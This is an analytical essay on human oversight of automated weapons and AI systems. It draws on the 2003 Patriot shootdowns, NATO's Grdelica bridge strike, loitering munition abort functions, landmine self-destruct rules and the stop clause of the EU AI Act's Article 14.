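The United States has been slow to put its principle into practice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the plan that implements the five principles. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026, and that the responsible office had filled three of its ten authorised positions in February. Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials acknowledged some weapons projects don't always follow the guidelines closely.

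### What the Patriot crews saw

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van where a small crew watches symbols on screens. The software classifies each object the radar tracks, for instance as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to approve each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever it has classified as a threat unless an operator stops it.

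In the early hours of 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to base. It killed both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, whose findings came out in 2004, reconstructed what the battery's crew had in front of them:

- The crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.
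- They interrogated the object electronically. Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that answers such a query with a code, but no answer came. The board thought a power failure on the Tornado was the likeliest reason.
- The object met all the criteria in the software for an anti-radiation missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence.
- They had about one minute to decide.

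Nothing on the screen suggested a fault. The board found that the classification criteria were too broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles used worldwide, rather than just those Iraq might have. The crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats and covered little about false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the air traffic around them. The board also concluded that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

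On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had displayed an incoming ballistic missile where there was none. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the battery was in automatic mode, but its launchers were on standby and could not fire. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the battery to bring its launchers to ready as a preparation, not as an order to fire. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it launched two missiles as soon as the launchers were ready.

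### Ten seconds to disagree

The two incidents differ in what would have happened if the crew had done nothing, and accounts of the Tornado shootdown also disagree on this. The British board described a crew that decided to launch, which suggests that the Tornado would have flown on if they had done nothing. In 2006, Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise automation, described both shootdowns as failures of a system in which the computer proposes an action and carries it out unless somebody objects. She put the time for a veto at ten seconds. In the Hornet case, once the launchers came to ready, a missile would launch unless somebody stopped it, and nobody had even ten seconds to do so.

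The time needed to stop a Patriot engagement has four parts: noticing the threat, deciding whether to veto, reaching the control, and the veto taking effect. The last two were close to zero, because the veto was within arm's reach and took effect at once. Noticing was also quick, since the display flagged the threat. Deciding took longer, because the operator had to find a reason to doubt the warning.

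The next table sets the two reported windows against three things a crew might do. The times for the crew's actions are invented.

| Crew's response to the symbol | Time needed (seconds) | Fits a 10-second veto? | Fits a 60-second decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read it and accept it | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Read it and repeat the electronic query | 20 | No | Yes |
| Read it, ask headquarters over the relay, wait for a reply | 75 | No | No |

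With ten seconds to decide, a crew has time only to agree with the system. A minute allows a second look at the same instruments, but this would not have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because the aircraft's dead transponder would not have answered a second query either. Only asking people with a wider view of the airspace could have shown that the aircraft was friendly, and that was the slowest check. A working data link would have put that wider view on the crew's screen in advance and cut the check to a few seconds.

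All of this has to happen before launch, even though the damage comes at impact. An interceptor that averages a kilometre a second reaches an aircraft 15 kilometres away in 15 seconds. The US military has two orders for that interval. "Cease engagement" stops the firing sequence but lets missiles in flight continue to their target. "Hold fire" is an emergency order under which the crew must also prevent missiles in flight from intercepting, "if technically possible". But a crew that had just mistaken the Tornado for a missile would have had no reason to give a "hold fire" order in those 15 seconds.

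The same problem affects systems in which a person must approve each strike. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough as AI identifies more of the targets and leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). According to the British account, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in that position and approved the launch in good faith.

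### Why the veto did not help

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its Patriot study in January 2005. The panel blamed poor identification of friendly aircraft, poor awareness of the wider air picture, and a way of operating that did not suit the war. The system worked largely automatically, and the crews' training taught them to trust the software. The panel thought this appropriate for a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at areas Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

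Much of the danger came from the large number of friendly sorties and the small number of real missiles. Suppose, for illustration, that the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000. Over 41,000 sorties, that would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the missile symbols would be friendly aircraft. A symbol for an anti-radiation missile was probably much less likely to be real, because Iraq's air force stayed on the ground during the war. A crew that knew this could have been skeptical of such a symbol in advance. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had learned to treat the classification as reliable, and nobody had told them how unlikely a real anti-radiation missile was.

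After the shootdowns, the Army asked John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for decades, to examine how crews worked with the automation. A senior commander was already worried that crews trusted it uncritically. Hawley argued that automation had changed the crew's job from tracking and identifying aircraft to watching a machine do it for long, dull hours and stepping in within seconds when it went wrong. People are bad at this, and a crew that rarely practises the task by hand loses the knowledge it needs to catch a mistake. In his 2017 essay *Patriot Wars*, he wrote that with an inadequately trained crew, such a system is "a de facto fully automated system".

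Hawley's point suggests a weakness in the directive's definition of supervision. Patriot's engineers gave operators a way to intervene, so on paper the system would probably have counted as operator-supervised. But the operators' ability to stop it before it did unacceptable damage depended on their training, their radio and the reliability of a symbol on a screen. The definition would work better if it required a test of the crew and the weapon together, including their response to false alarms.

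Other parts of the 2023 text address what went wrong. Before the forces field a weapon that needs senior review, officials must verify that training and interfaces have been shown to let operators exercise appropriate judgement. Patriot in its defensive role would probably be exempt from that review, but the general rules on testing and interfaces would still apply. The requirement to make clear which actions operators perform and which the system performs is closely relevant to the Hornet shootdown, since the officer who ordered the launchers to ready evidently did not expect the system to fire by itself. The limits on time and area would not have prevented either shootdown, because both launches were quick and within the area the batteries were defending.

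The "governable" principle would not have helped much either. The software that classified the Tornado was working by its designers' standards, and its behaviour would have seemed unintended only to someone who knew the object was a Tornado.

### The case for firing without waiting

Defenders of automatic air defence can fairly reply that waiting for a person can also kill. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two anti-ship missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship carried Phalanx, a gun that can detect and shoot incoming missiles automatically, but the crew had left it on standby and it never fired. In February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud because a timing error in its software made it look in the wrong place, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers. Human hesitation played no part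 at Dhahran, but the deaths show how much harm a missed interception can do.

The argument is stronger when missiles are fast and numerous. Suppose a ship's radar first detects a sea-skimming missile 28 kilometres away, flying at a kilometre a second. The crew has 28 seconds. If an operator takes six seconds to check and approve each interception, one missile is manageable. If five arrive together, the operator approves the last interception after 30 seconds, two seconds after that missile has hit, even without counting the interceptor's flight time. If the ship required approval for each shot, an enemy could get a missile through by firing five at once.

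The directive takes this into account. Its definition of failure specifies that minimising failures means bringing the risk of unintended engagements down to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, and that it "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". For an air defence battery, then, a halted state is safe only if nothing is coming. (Firms that trade shares by computer have a civilian version of the same trouble with speed.)

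The reply justifies automatic fire when missiles come fast or in large numbers. It is a much weaker defence of how Patriot was operating in March 2003, when friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles and the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to deal with a single track. The Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement and control, along with changes to the software, displays and training. One way to give operators more control is to use automatic fire against a salvo and require human approval for a lone, ambiguous track. But someone would then have to switch modes under pressure, and Patriot shot down the Hornet after someone changed a setting without realising what the system would do next.

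Some remedies could reduce mistaken firings without making crews hesitate. Narrower criteria for classifying a target as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile might have kept the false symbol off the screen of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, without slowing the response to a real missile. A working data link would have helped that crew recognise the aircraft within the minute they had.

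## Weapons that cannot be called back: the Grdelica bridge strike and self-deactivating mines

A Patriot interceptor reaches its target within seconds, so a crew that has fired by mistake can do very little about it. Other weapons stay dangerous for much longer after a person releases them. A guided bomb may glide for half a minute, a drone may search for hours, and a mine may lie in the ground for years. The longer a weapon takes to strike, the more likely it is that circumstances change after its release.

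### The duty to call off an attack

The main legal rule is Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under it, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

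Article 57(2)(b) does not say whom it binds, unlike the paragraph before it, which addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, explains that it binds planners and, above all, the people carrying out the attack, who may learn something the planners did not know. If a bomber crew ordered to destroy a command centre sees a red cross on the roof, it must break off the attack, report what it saw and ask for confirmation. The crew cannot use its orders as an excuse for continuing.

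Some scholars make an exception for judgements about excessive harm. If the planners need every bridge over a river destroyed, a pilot who sees only one bridge cannot know the military value of destroying it. Quéguiner accepts that the rule is harder to apply here but rejects the exception. A tank driver who sees fleeing civilians sheltering under the target bridge must at least hold fire until they can leave or a superior confirms the order.

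The United States has not ratified Protocol I. The Lieber Institute's *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual* (2024) notes that a state in that position may have to look to customary law, which binds states through their general practice. The ICRC lists the duty to cancel as customary Rule 19, which requires each party to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend such an attack.

The word "feasible" matters because the duty presupposes that someone can see the problem and still act on it. Quéguiner retells a story from a NATO briefing in April 1999, in which a pilot who had already launched a guided weapon at a radar noticed a church near the target and steered the weapon into a wood, where it exploded harmlessly. A gunner who fires an ordinary artillery shell cannot watch it arrive or change its course.

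Artillery is lawful even though a shell cannot be recalled once fired, so Article 57(2)(b) can hardly mean that every weapon must have an abort function. More plausibly, the duty to call off an attack applies only while attackers have the means to do so. On that reading, though, a force could escape the duty by choosing weapons it cannot recall.

Article 57 also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions when they choose their weapons and methods. According to Quéguiner, states have no duty to buy the most precise weapons on the market, but they must use the ones they own where that is practicable. By the same reasoning, a force that owns drones both with and without an abort function could be required to use those with one where practicable. Planners must also update their information if time passes between the decision and the attack, but they cannot send an update to a drone that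 searches without a communications link.

### The strike of 12 April 1999

During the Kosovo war, NATO bombed the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia for eleven weeks. One target was a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia, which NATO believed was part of a supply route for Serb forces in Kosovo. At about 11.40 a.m. on 12 April 1999, an aircraft launched a guided bomb at the bridge from many miles away. A passenger train travelling from Belgrade towards the Macedonian border reached the bridge before the bomb did. The bomb cut the second carriage in half. The aircraft came round again and aimed another bomb at the opposite end of the bridge, and that bomb also hit the train. At least ten people died and at least fifteen were injured.

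The ICTY, the UN tribunal for crimes in the former Yugoslavia, received many requests to investigate NATO's bombing campaign. In May 1999 its prosecutor set up a committee to advise on whether there was a sufficient basis to investigate. The committee worked only from documents, and NATO answered its questions in general terms. CBS News (2000) reported that the committee did not interview the people who had directed or carried out the bombing. The committee's account of what happened in the cockpit therefore rests largely on NATO's press briefings, the video NATO released and a technical study by a German critic, Ekkehard Wenz.

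General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, gave NATO's account the day after the strike. He said that the pilot was looking at a screen about five inches across and concentrating on his aim point when the train appeared "with less than a second to go", too late to divert the bomb.

Wenz questioned the speed of the video and concluded that the person guiding the bomb had considerably more time. The German newspaper *Frankfurter Rundschau* later reported that NATO had shown the video at three times its real speed, which made the train seem to race into the picture. According to Amnesty International's *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia, “Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?*, NATO's spokesman, Jamie Shea, said analysts speeded up the tapes because they had so many to review.

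The committee did not decide who was right. It reasoned that even on Wenz's estimate the person guiding the bomb had "less than 7 or 8 seconds in all probability" to react, while flying in a fast aircraft and doing several things at once. Wenz also believed that the aircraft was a two-seat F-15E and that its weapons officer guided the bomb and aimed at the train on purpose. The committee thought it irrelevant which crew member guided the bomb. It found another reading of the video equally possible, since the cross hairs stayed on the bridge throughout and the train came into view only while the bomb was in flight.

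### Could seven seconds have been enough?

The committee did not calculate whether the crew could have steered the bomb away in the time Wenz allowed. A rough calculation shows how much depends on the disputed seconds. Suppose the bomb had to land 100 metres from its aim point to spare the train, and the person guiding it needed four seconds to notice the train and decide to divert. If the bomb's sideways acceleration is constant, the distance it moves sideways is half that acceleration multiplied by the square of the time left. The table gives the required acceleration in multiples of gravity (g).

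| Warning before impact | Time left to steer | Sideways acceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | None | Too late |
| 5 seconds | 1 second | 20 g |
| 7.5 seconds | 3.5 seconds | 1.7 g |
| 20 seconds | 16 seconds | 0.1 g |

An unpowered bomb with small fins could not make the 20 g turn that NATO's account requires, so on that account nobody could have saved the train once the bomb was on its way. It might manage the 1.7 g turn that Wenz's account requires, so a crew that reacted quickly and had an empty hillside in view might just have saved the train. The four seconds are generous to the crew, because Clark described someone staring at a single point on a small screen, not watching the track for traffic.

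The committee concluded that the information about the first bomb did not provide a sufficient basis for an investigation. That seems right for the seconds after release, but it has little bearing on the hours before. Quéguiner gives the timing of an attack as an example of a precaution, and notes that in the Second World War the Allies bombed factories in occupied countries when the workers were away. A railway bridge does not move, so an attacker can often attack when no passenger train is due, or have somebody watch the line on either side.

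### The second bomb

The crew could have withheld the second bomb without any special technology. By then they knew that they had hit a train. Clark explained that the pilot believed he still had to accomplish his mission, so he aimed at the end of the bridge opposite the side the train had come from. The train had slid forward after the first impact, and smoke and cloud covered the bridge as the second bomb approached.

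In the pilot's defence, the committee considered the bridge a legitimate military target, and it was still standing. If he thought the train was clear of the other end, he might have expected little further harm. The bridge's size weakens this defence. Clark called it relatively long, but Wenz estimated its length at 50 metres, and a train of five carriages is usually at least twice as long. Aiming at the far end could not have put much distance between the bomb and the passengers. If smoke hid the target, the crew also had a reason to suspend the attack until they could see.

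The committee members disagreed about whether the second bomb involved recklessness, but they agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate it. They also found no information that called for an investigation of commanders. Amnesty International criticised the decision to continue the attack after the first bomb had hit the train.

The committee was advising on criminal investigations, for which it wanted credible evidence of a crime. A state can breach the duty to suspend an attack without any individual being guilty of a crime, so the outcome is not a finding that the crew complied with Article 57(2)(b).

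Two days after Grdelica, NATO suspended an attack in progress, but late. Its aircraft began bombing vehicles near Djakovica in Kosovo at about 11.10 a.m. The pilots, flying at 15,000 feet or higher, took the vehicles for a military convoy. At roughly 12.40 p.m. somebody raised a doubt, because Serb forces did not usually travel in convoys of that size. At around 1 p.m. NATO ordered the pilots to stop until the target could be verified, and it cancelled the attack when a slower aircraft reported a mixture of military and civilian vehicles. By then the attack had killed some 70 to 75 civilians.

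The order to stop came nearly two hours after the first bomb, and nobody voiced a doubt for the first hour and a half. The committee counted in NATO's favour the fact that the attack stopped once the crews suspected that civilians were present. Quéguiner agrees that the planners acted properly once they had doubts, but points out that they could still be liable if they should have doubted sooner.

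### Weapons that wait before they strike

Loitering munitions are drones that carry a warhead, circle over an area and dive on a target. Many give their operators much more time than the crew had at Grdelica. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 of them, which at least 16 states had acquired. Makers advertise most of them as needing a person's approval for each strike, and many have an "abort" or "wave-off" function to cancel it.

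The operator of the Harop, a drone made by Israel Aerospace Industries, chooses the area where it circles, can redirect it in flight, inspects the target on a video feed before approving an attack, and can break the attack off. According to the maker, the operator can then attack again with the same drone. Calling off an attack therefore wastes much less than diverting a bomb into a wood, where the bomb is lost, so the operator has less reason to press on.

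A hypothetical example shows how much time loitering adds for stopping an attack. Suppose a guided bomb glides for 30 seconds, while a loitering drone circles for an hour and then dives for 12 seconds. In both cases the operator needs four seconds to notice a problem and decide to abort, and the weapon needs three seconds to turn away. The bomb's operator can respond to anything that appears in the first 23 seconds after release, while the drone's operator has the hour of circling and the first five seconds of the dive.

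The drone's advantage disappears in the last seven seconds. If a bus turns the corner five seconds before impact, either weapon will hit it. Most of the drone's extra time also comes before anyone has picked a target, so it helps only if the operator uses it to study the surroundings.

Some makers have gone further and designed munitions that can be recovered. Teledyne FLIR says the fuze on its Rogue 1 lets the operator disarm the drone safely and recover it during or after flight, according to Shephard's *Teledyne FLIR white paper provides guidance on reusable loitering munitions* (2025). A recovered drone with a disarmed fuze is much closer to a safe state than one that has broken off its dive and circles with a live warhead until its battery runs out.

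All these descriptions come from the weapons' manufacturers. Bode and Watts stress that open sources contain little information about how soldiers operate the weapons in combat, so a brochure's mention of an abort button is weak evidence that anyone uses it in time.

### When the radio link fails

A drone like the Harop that needs approval for each attack should not strike if its link fails while it is circling. If the link fails after the operator has approved the attack, the drone may continue its dive with nobody able to stop it, unless its designers have programmed it to break off. In the invented example above, an enemy could prevent the operator from aborting the attack by jamming the link for just the 12 seconds of the dive.

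Some weapons can abort an attack without a communications link. The Harpy, an older Israeli anti-radar drone, can fly for nine hours and attack without an operator's direct supervision. If the radar's signal disappears, the drone can automatically break off and resume circling. Nothing else triggers the abort, so the Harpy would not turn away if ambulances parked beside a radar that kept transmitting.

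Engineers could write more conditions of this kind. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, describes calls to build boundaries, abort rules, and conditions for waiting, rerouting or engaging when the link or navigation is poor into the machines themselves. It also raises the question of what evidence a drone must gather before it regains a permission it has lost. If a drone stops attacking because it has lost track of its position, an enemy could send it a false position inside its permitted area, and the drone may then resume attacks in the wrong place.

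Civilian drones have an easier version of the problem. Topcon's manual for a survey drone lists three procedures for a lost link, and the pilot has to choose one each time the drone is switched on. In one of them, a drone more than 20 metres above its take-off height stops and flies straight home. This would be a poor default for a drone with a live warhead, because it would fly back to the soldiers who launched it. But a military could also require somebody to choose a procedure before every flight.

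Other weapons may be able to attack without a data link. The ICRC (2023) noted that most makers describe a human operator as controlling the release of force, while some also hint that their munitions could attack without one, and it gave the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone, as an example. UN experts reported in March 2021 that forces in Libya had used such weapons, programmed to attack without a data connection to their operators. It is still unclear whether any of them did so. An abort function is useless in that mode, so only the limits that makers and commanders set before launch can reduce the harm.

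### The one-hour rule of 1907

Weapons law dealt with weapons that their users could no longer control long before drones existed. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, sea mines that had drifted away from the fighting sank neutral merchant ships. In response, Hague Convention VIII of 1907 set rules for how mines must be built. In the English text that the US State Department publishes, Article 1 forbids laying unanchored automatic contact mines unless they are built to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them.

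The wording specifies how long the weapon may remain dangerous and when that period begins, both of which "timely" in the Geneva draft leaves open. It also limits the area of danger. In a current of two knots, a mine drifts about 3.7 kilometres in an hour, so ships further than that from where the layer lost control would be safe from it if the mechanism worked.

The Convention requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, rather than after a set time. A mine that stays anchored can remain dangerous indefinitely.

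The study *1907 Hague Convention VIII* finds that the Convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, and that it covers only contact mines, not modern mines that react to a ship's magnetism or sound. The study nevertheless concludes that the Convention influenced the customary law on sea mines. The Convention also set no test or permitted failure rate, so a navy could install a mechanism that often jammed and still argue that it had constructed the mines to become harmless.

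### Failure rates for landmines

The CCW's rules on landmines do give failure rates. The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, tightened the earlier rules and applies these rates to anti-personnel mines that artillery, rockets or aircraft scatter from a distance. Nobody can fence off such mines or map them precisely as they land.

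A technical annex requires makers to design and build the mines so that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a self-deactivation mechanism as a back-up. With both mechanisms, no more than one in a thousand activated mines may still work as a mine 120 days after it was laid.

Suppose an army scatters 10,000 such mines that only just meet the annex's minimum standard. The table also shows the total mine-days over ten years, where a mine-day is one working mine on the ground for one day.

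| Period | Mines that may still work | Mine-days |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 days | 10,000 | 300,000 |
| Day 30 to day 120 | 1,000 | 90,000 |
| Day 120 to ten years | 10 | 35,300 |

If 1,000 mines fail to self-destruct, the back-up must disable at least 990 of them, a 99% success rate. If only 500 fail, a 98% success rate is enough to leave no more than ten. The annex sets the combined result and lets engineers decide how much each mechanism contributes.

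The total over ten years is about 425,000 mine-days. Without either mechanism, 10,000 mines that all kept working would produce 36.5 million, roughly 86 times as many. About 70% of the permitted total falls in the first 30 days, when every mine may be live, so the limits protect a farmer who returns the following year far better than a family that flees across the field in the first week.

Self-destruction normally leaves no mine to find, but after 120 days there may be 1,000 mines that did not self-destruct, of which ten still work. The other 990 contain explosive, and nobody can tell by looking which ones are dead. Self-deactivation makes each remaining mine probably safe, but a clearance team has to treat all 1,000 as live. The Protocol still requires the parties to clear mines after hostilities end.

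Some mines carry an anti-handling device, which goes off when someone tampers with the mine. The Protocol also prohibits using a self-deactivating mine whose anti-handling device can still function after the mine itself has stopped working. Otherwise, a mine that no longer exploded when stepped on could still kill the person who came to remove it.

### Where the numbers do not apply

For anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand, the Protocol accepts human supervision in place of these mechanisms. The mines need not meet the failure rates if they lie in a marked area that military personnel monitor and that is fenced or otherwise closed to civilians. The army must clear them before abandoning the area, unless it hands the area over to another state's forces that take on the same duties. Scattered anti-personnel mines do not qualify for this exception. The Protocol's choice between mechanisms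 and supervision is stricter than the "and/or" in the Geneva draft on autonomous weapons, because it accepts supervision only where people are present to carry it out.

The rules for scattered anti-vehicle mines, which can destroy a bus, are much looser than those for anti-personnel mines. Anti-vehicle mines need an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, and a back-up, only "to the extent feasible", and the Protocol sets no percentages or time limits for them.

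States could also postpone compliance for older anti-personnel mines for up to nine years after the Protocol took effect. In the meantime, scattered mines had to meet either the self-destruction or the self-deactivation requirement. In the example, mines that could only self-destruct could leave 1,000 working instead of ten. Belarus invoked the postponement provision in 2004, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. The percentages are irrelevant for states that belong to the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel mines altogether.

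### Why timers get numbers

Weapons law sets numerical standards for weapons that must stop themselves, but mostly uses words such as "feasible" when people must stop them. One reason is that engineers can test a timer by activating a thousand mines on a range and counting how many still work after 120 days. They cannot test in the same way whether a pilot will notice a train, because that depends on the screen, the weather, the pilot's workload and the train. A trading firm faces a similar limit on what it can measure in advance, because it can cancel an order only until another party accepts it, and it does not control when that happens.

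Copying the mine figures would make no sense for drones. The thirty-day limit is a military compromise for mines that block ground for weeks, and a drone with nine hours of fuel would meet it without any deactivation mechanism. The structure of the mine rules would transfer much better. They set a maximum time, the event from which it is counted and a permitted failure rate, and they require a back-up that does not depend on the main mechanism.

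The 1907 wording fits a lost radio link especially well. A rule could require a drone to become harmless within, say, 20 minutes after its operator ceases to control it. An enemy could still disable drones by jamming them, but it would have to keep jamming them for 20 minutes, and a drone could meanwhile complete an attack that its operator had already approved. With a specific figure to start from, states could debate how long the delay should be and whether a drone should attack at all during it.

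## Article 14(4)(e): what the stop clause requires

The stop clause in the EU's AI Act lacks the time limit, failure rate and back-up that the 1996 mine rules set. Between 2019 and 2024, its drafters added a condition on the state a system must be in when it stops, but none on how quickly it must stop.

### From a checklist question to a legal duty

In April 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published voluntary ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, with a list of questions for developers. For autonomous and self-learning systems, the experts asked whether the developer had ensured "a stop button or procedure to safely abort an operation where needed". They also asked whether this procedure would abort the process entirely, abort part of it, or hand control to a human.

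To answer their second question, a developer has to choose an outcome. If an AI system runs the heating in a care home, aborting the process entirely could leave the residents in the cold. Aborting part of it might stop the system from changing the heating in one wing, and handing over control would let the caretaker set the thermostat.

The Commission's legislative proposal of April 2021 turned the experts' first question into a duty. Overseers had to be able to intervene in a high-risk system, or interrupt it through a stop button or a similar procedure. The proposal dropped the word "safely" and the choice of outcomes. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) examines this version. The proposal's general duty to design systems that people can effectively oversee survived into the Act.

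On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted an amendment to the proposal that required the stop to let the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The amendment made an exception where human interference would increase the risks or harm the system's performance, judged by the generally acknowledged state of the art. The final text of 2024 kept the safe-state requirement and dropped the exception.

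| Text | Ways to stop | Safe state | Way out for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics guidelines, April 2019 (voluntary) | Stop button or procedure that aborts all or part of the process, or hands over to a human | "Safely abort" | "Where needed" |
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Intervene, or interrupt by stop button or similar procedure | No mention | "As appropriate to the circumstances" |
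| Parliament's amendment, June 2023 | Same | Added | Exception where interference raises risk or harms performance |
| AI Act, 2024 | Same | Kept | No exception, but "as appropriate and proportionate" |

The half of Parliament's exception that concerned risk was sensible, because switching off a machine can be more dangerous than leaving it on. Its loss probably matters little, because the clause requires the system to halt in a safe state. If cutting the power would endanger people, the provider has to find another way to stop it.

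The half that concerned performance would have been a much bigger loophole. If a system made fewer mistakes on average than the officials it replaced, its provider could have argued that almost any human interference makes the results worse, so nobody should have a stop button. The final Act does not support that argument, which is a gain for overseers.

### "Intervene" or "interrupt"

The current text on the European Commission's website puts the duty on the provider. The clause covers only high-risk systems, so it applies to an AI agent only if the agent's use, or the product it belongs to, is high-risk.

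The first difficulty is that the clause joins two abilities with "or". A program that ranks job applicants could come in two versions. In one, the recruiter can change the criteria while the program runs, but only the software company can halt it. In the other, the recruiter has a pause button but cannot adjust anything. On a literal reading both versions comply, because each gives the recruiter one of the two abilities.

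That reading is weaker than it looks, because Article 14 as a whole requires oversight to be effective. If the ranking program starts rejecting every applicant over fifty, and adjusting the criteria does not help, a recruiter who cannot halt it has no effective oversight. A provider that relied on "or" in such a case would risk breaching the article.

### "A similar procedure"

The phrase "similar procedure" allows for systems without a physical button, so a menu command or a documented way of disconnecting a server would satisfy the clause. AESIA (2025), the Spanish AI supervisor, reads the clause as requiring a mechanism for deactivating the system, an associated procedure, or both.

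The clause is less clear about how similar to a stop button the procedure has to be. Suppose the only way to stop a system is to email the software company, whose help desk answers on weekdays. An overseer who noticed a fault on a Friday evening could not get the system stopped until Monday. The system would eventually halt, as it would with a stop button, but the Act requires that the overseers themselves be able to interrupt it, and here only the help desk can.

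### "A safe state"

The purpose of Article 14 gives some guidance on the undefined phrase "safe state". Oversight has to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, so "safe" should mean more than that the equipment poses no physical danger. If an agency halts the software that pays disability benefits and has no other way to pay them, the halt puts claimants at risk even though the computers are safe.

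The procedure must allow the system "to come to a halt", and that wording leaves room for a system that finishes something first. This can be the better design. If a payment program stops halfway through writing a bank transfer, it may pay the same person twice after a restart, so it should complete the transfer and then stop. But a provider could use the same freedom to let the program finish the night's batch, and everyone left in the batch would get a payment or a refusal after the overseer had pressed stop. Safety standards for machines cover this choice in much more detail than the Act does.

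### "As appropriate and proportionate"

This qualifier opens the list of abilities in paragraph 4, so it also applies to the stop clause. Paragraph 3 also requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Providers need to build measures into the system only "when technically feasible".

A stop button would add almost nothing to a program that scores a loan application when a bank clerk clicks on it, because the clerk can stop the program by not clicking. If the bank runs the same program overnight to cut the credit limits of 50,000 existing customers, somebody needs to be able to halt it. The qualifier lets the law treat the two uses differently, which seems right. It also means the provider makes the first judgement about whether its system needs a stop function.

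### Who has to stop the system, and how soon

The stop clause gives overseers the ability to stop a system but does not oblige anyone to use it. Other parts of the Act impose duties to stop, and most of those provisions include a word about timing.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor the system. If they have reason to think it may present a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities "without undue delay" and suspend its use.

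In that sentence, "without undue delay" grammatically applies to the duty to inform. The duty to suspend has its own "shall" and no wording about timing. A court would be unlikely to accept that a deployer may report a danger quickly and then keep using the system for a month, but the drafting is loose on suspension, where speed matters most.

Providers have a stricter deadline under Article 20. If they have reason to consider that a system breaks the Act, they must "immediately" correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, according to the European Commission's *Article 20* page. A software company may therefore have a legal duty to switch off its customers' systems. By contrast, under the White House memorandum of June 2026, no company may have the ability to disable American military AI.

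| Provision | Who must act | What triggers the duty | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(e) | Provider makes the stop available | No trigger | None |
| Article 26(5) | Deployer suspends use | Reason to think the system may present a risk even if the deployer follows the instructions | "Without undue delay", at least for reporting |
| Article 20(1) | Provider corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls | Reason to think the system breaks the Act | "Immediately" |
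| Article 26(10) | Police stop a use and delete its data | Refusal of authorisation | "With immediate effect" |
| Article 79(2) | Company that the authority orders to act | Authority finds that a risky system breaks the Act | Period set by the authority, 15 working days at most |

Under Article 26(10), police who use AI to identify a suspect from recorded footage need authorisation from a judge or a comparable authority, either in advance or within 48 hours of starting. If the authority refuses, they must stop that use at once and delete the personal data linked to it. The rule can cover both the speed of the stop and what the system has already produced because its trigger is a formal, dated decision, whereas someone has to notice an anomaly on a screen.

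Each period in the table starts only once somebody has a reason to act, so none of them limits the time it takes to notice a problem. The deployer's monitoring duty covers that time, but deployers monitor "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the provider's instructions call for a weekly check of the error rate, a deployer who checks once a week has followed them. Financial institutions can instead meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law.

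### Limits that need no one to react

Other parts of the Act deal with systems that are too fast or too busy for a person to stop. Article 9 requires a provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and eliminate or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. It must control the risks it cannot eliminate, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds that it defined beforehand. A provider could choose the time from fault to halt as a metric, although the article does not mention it.

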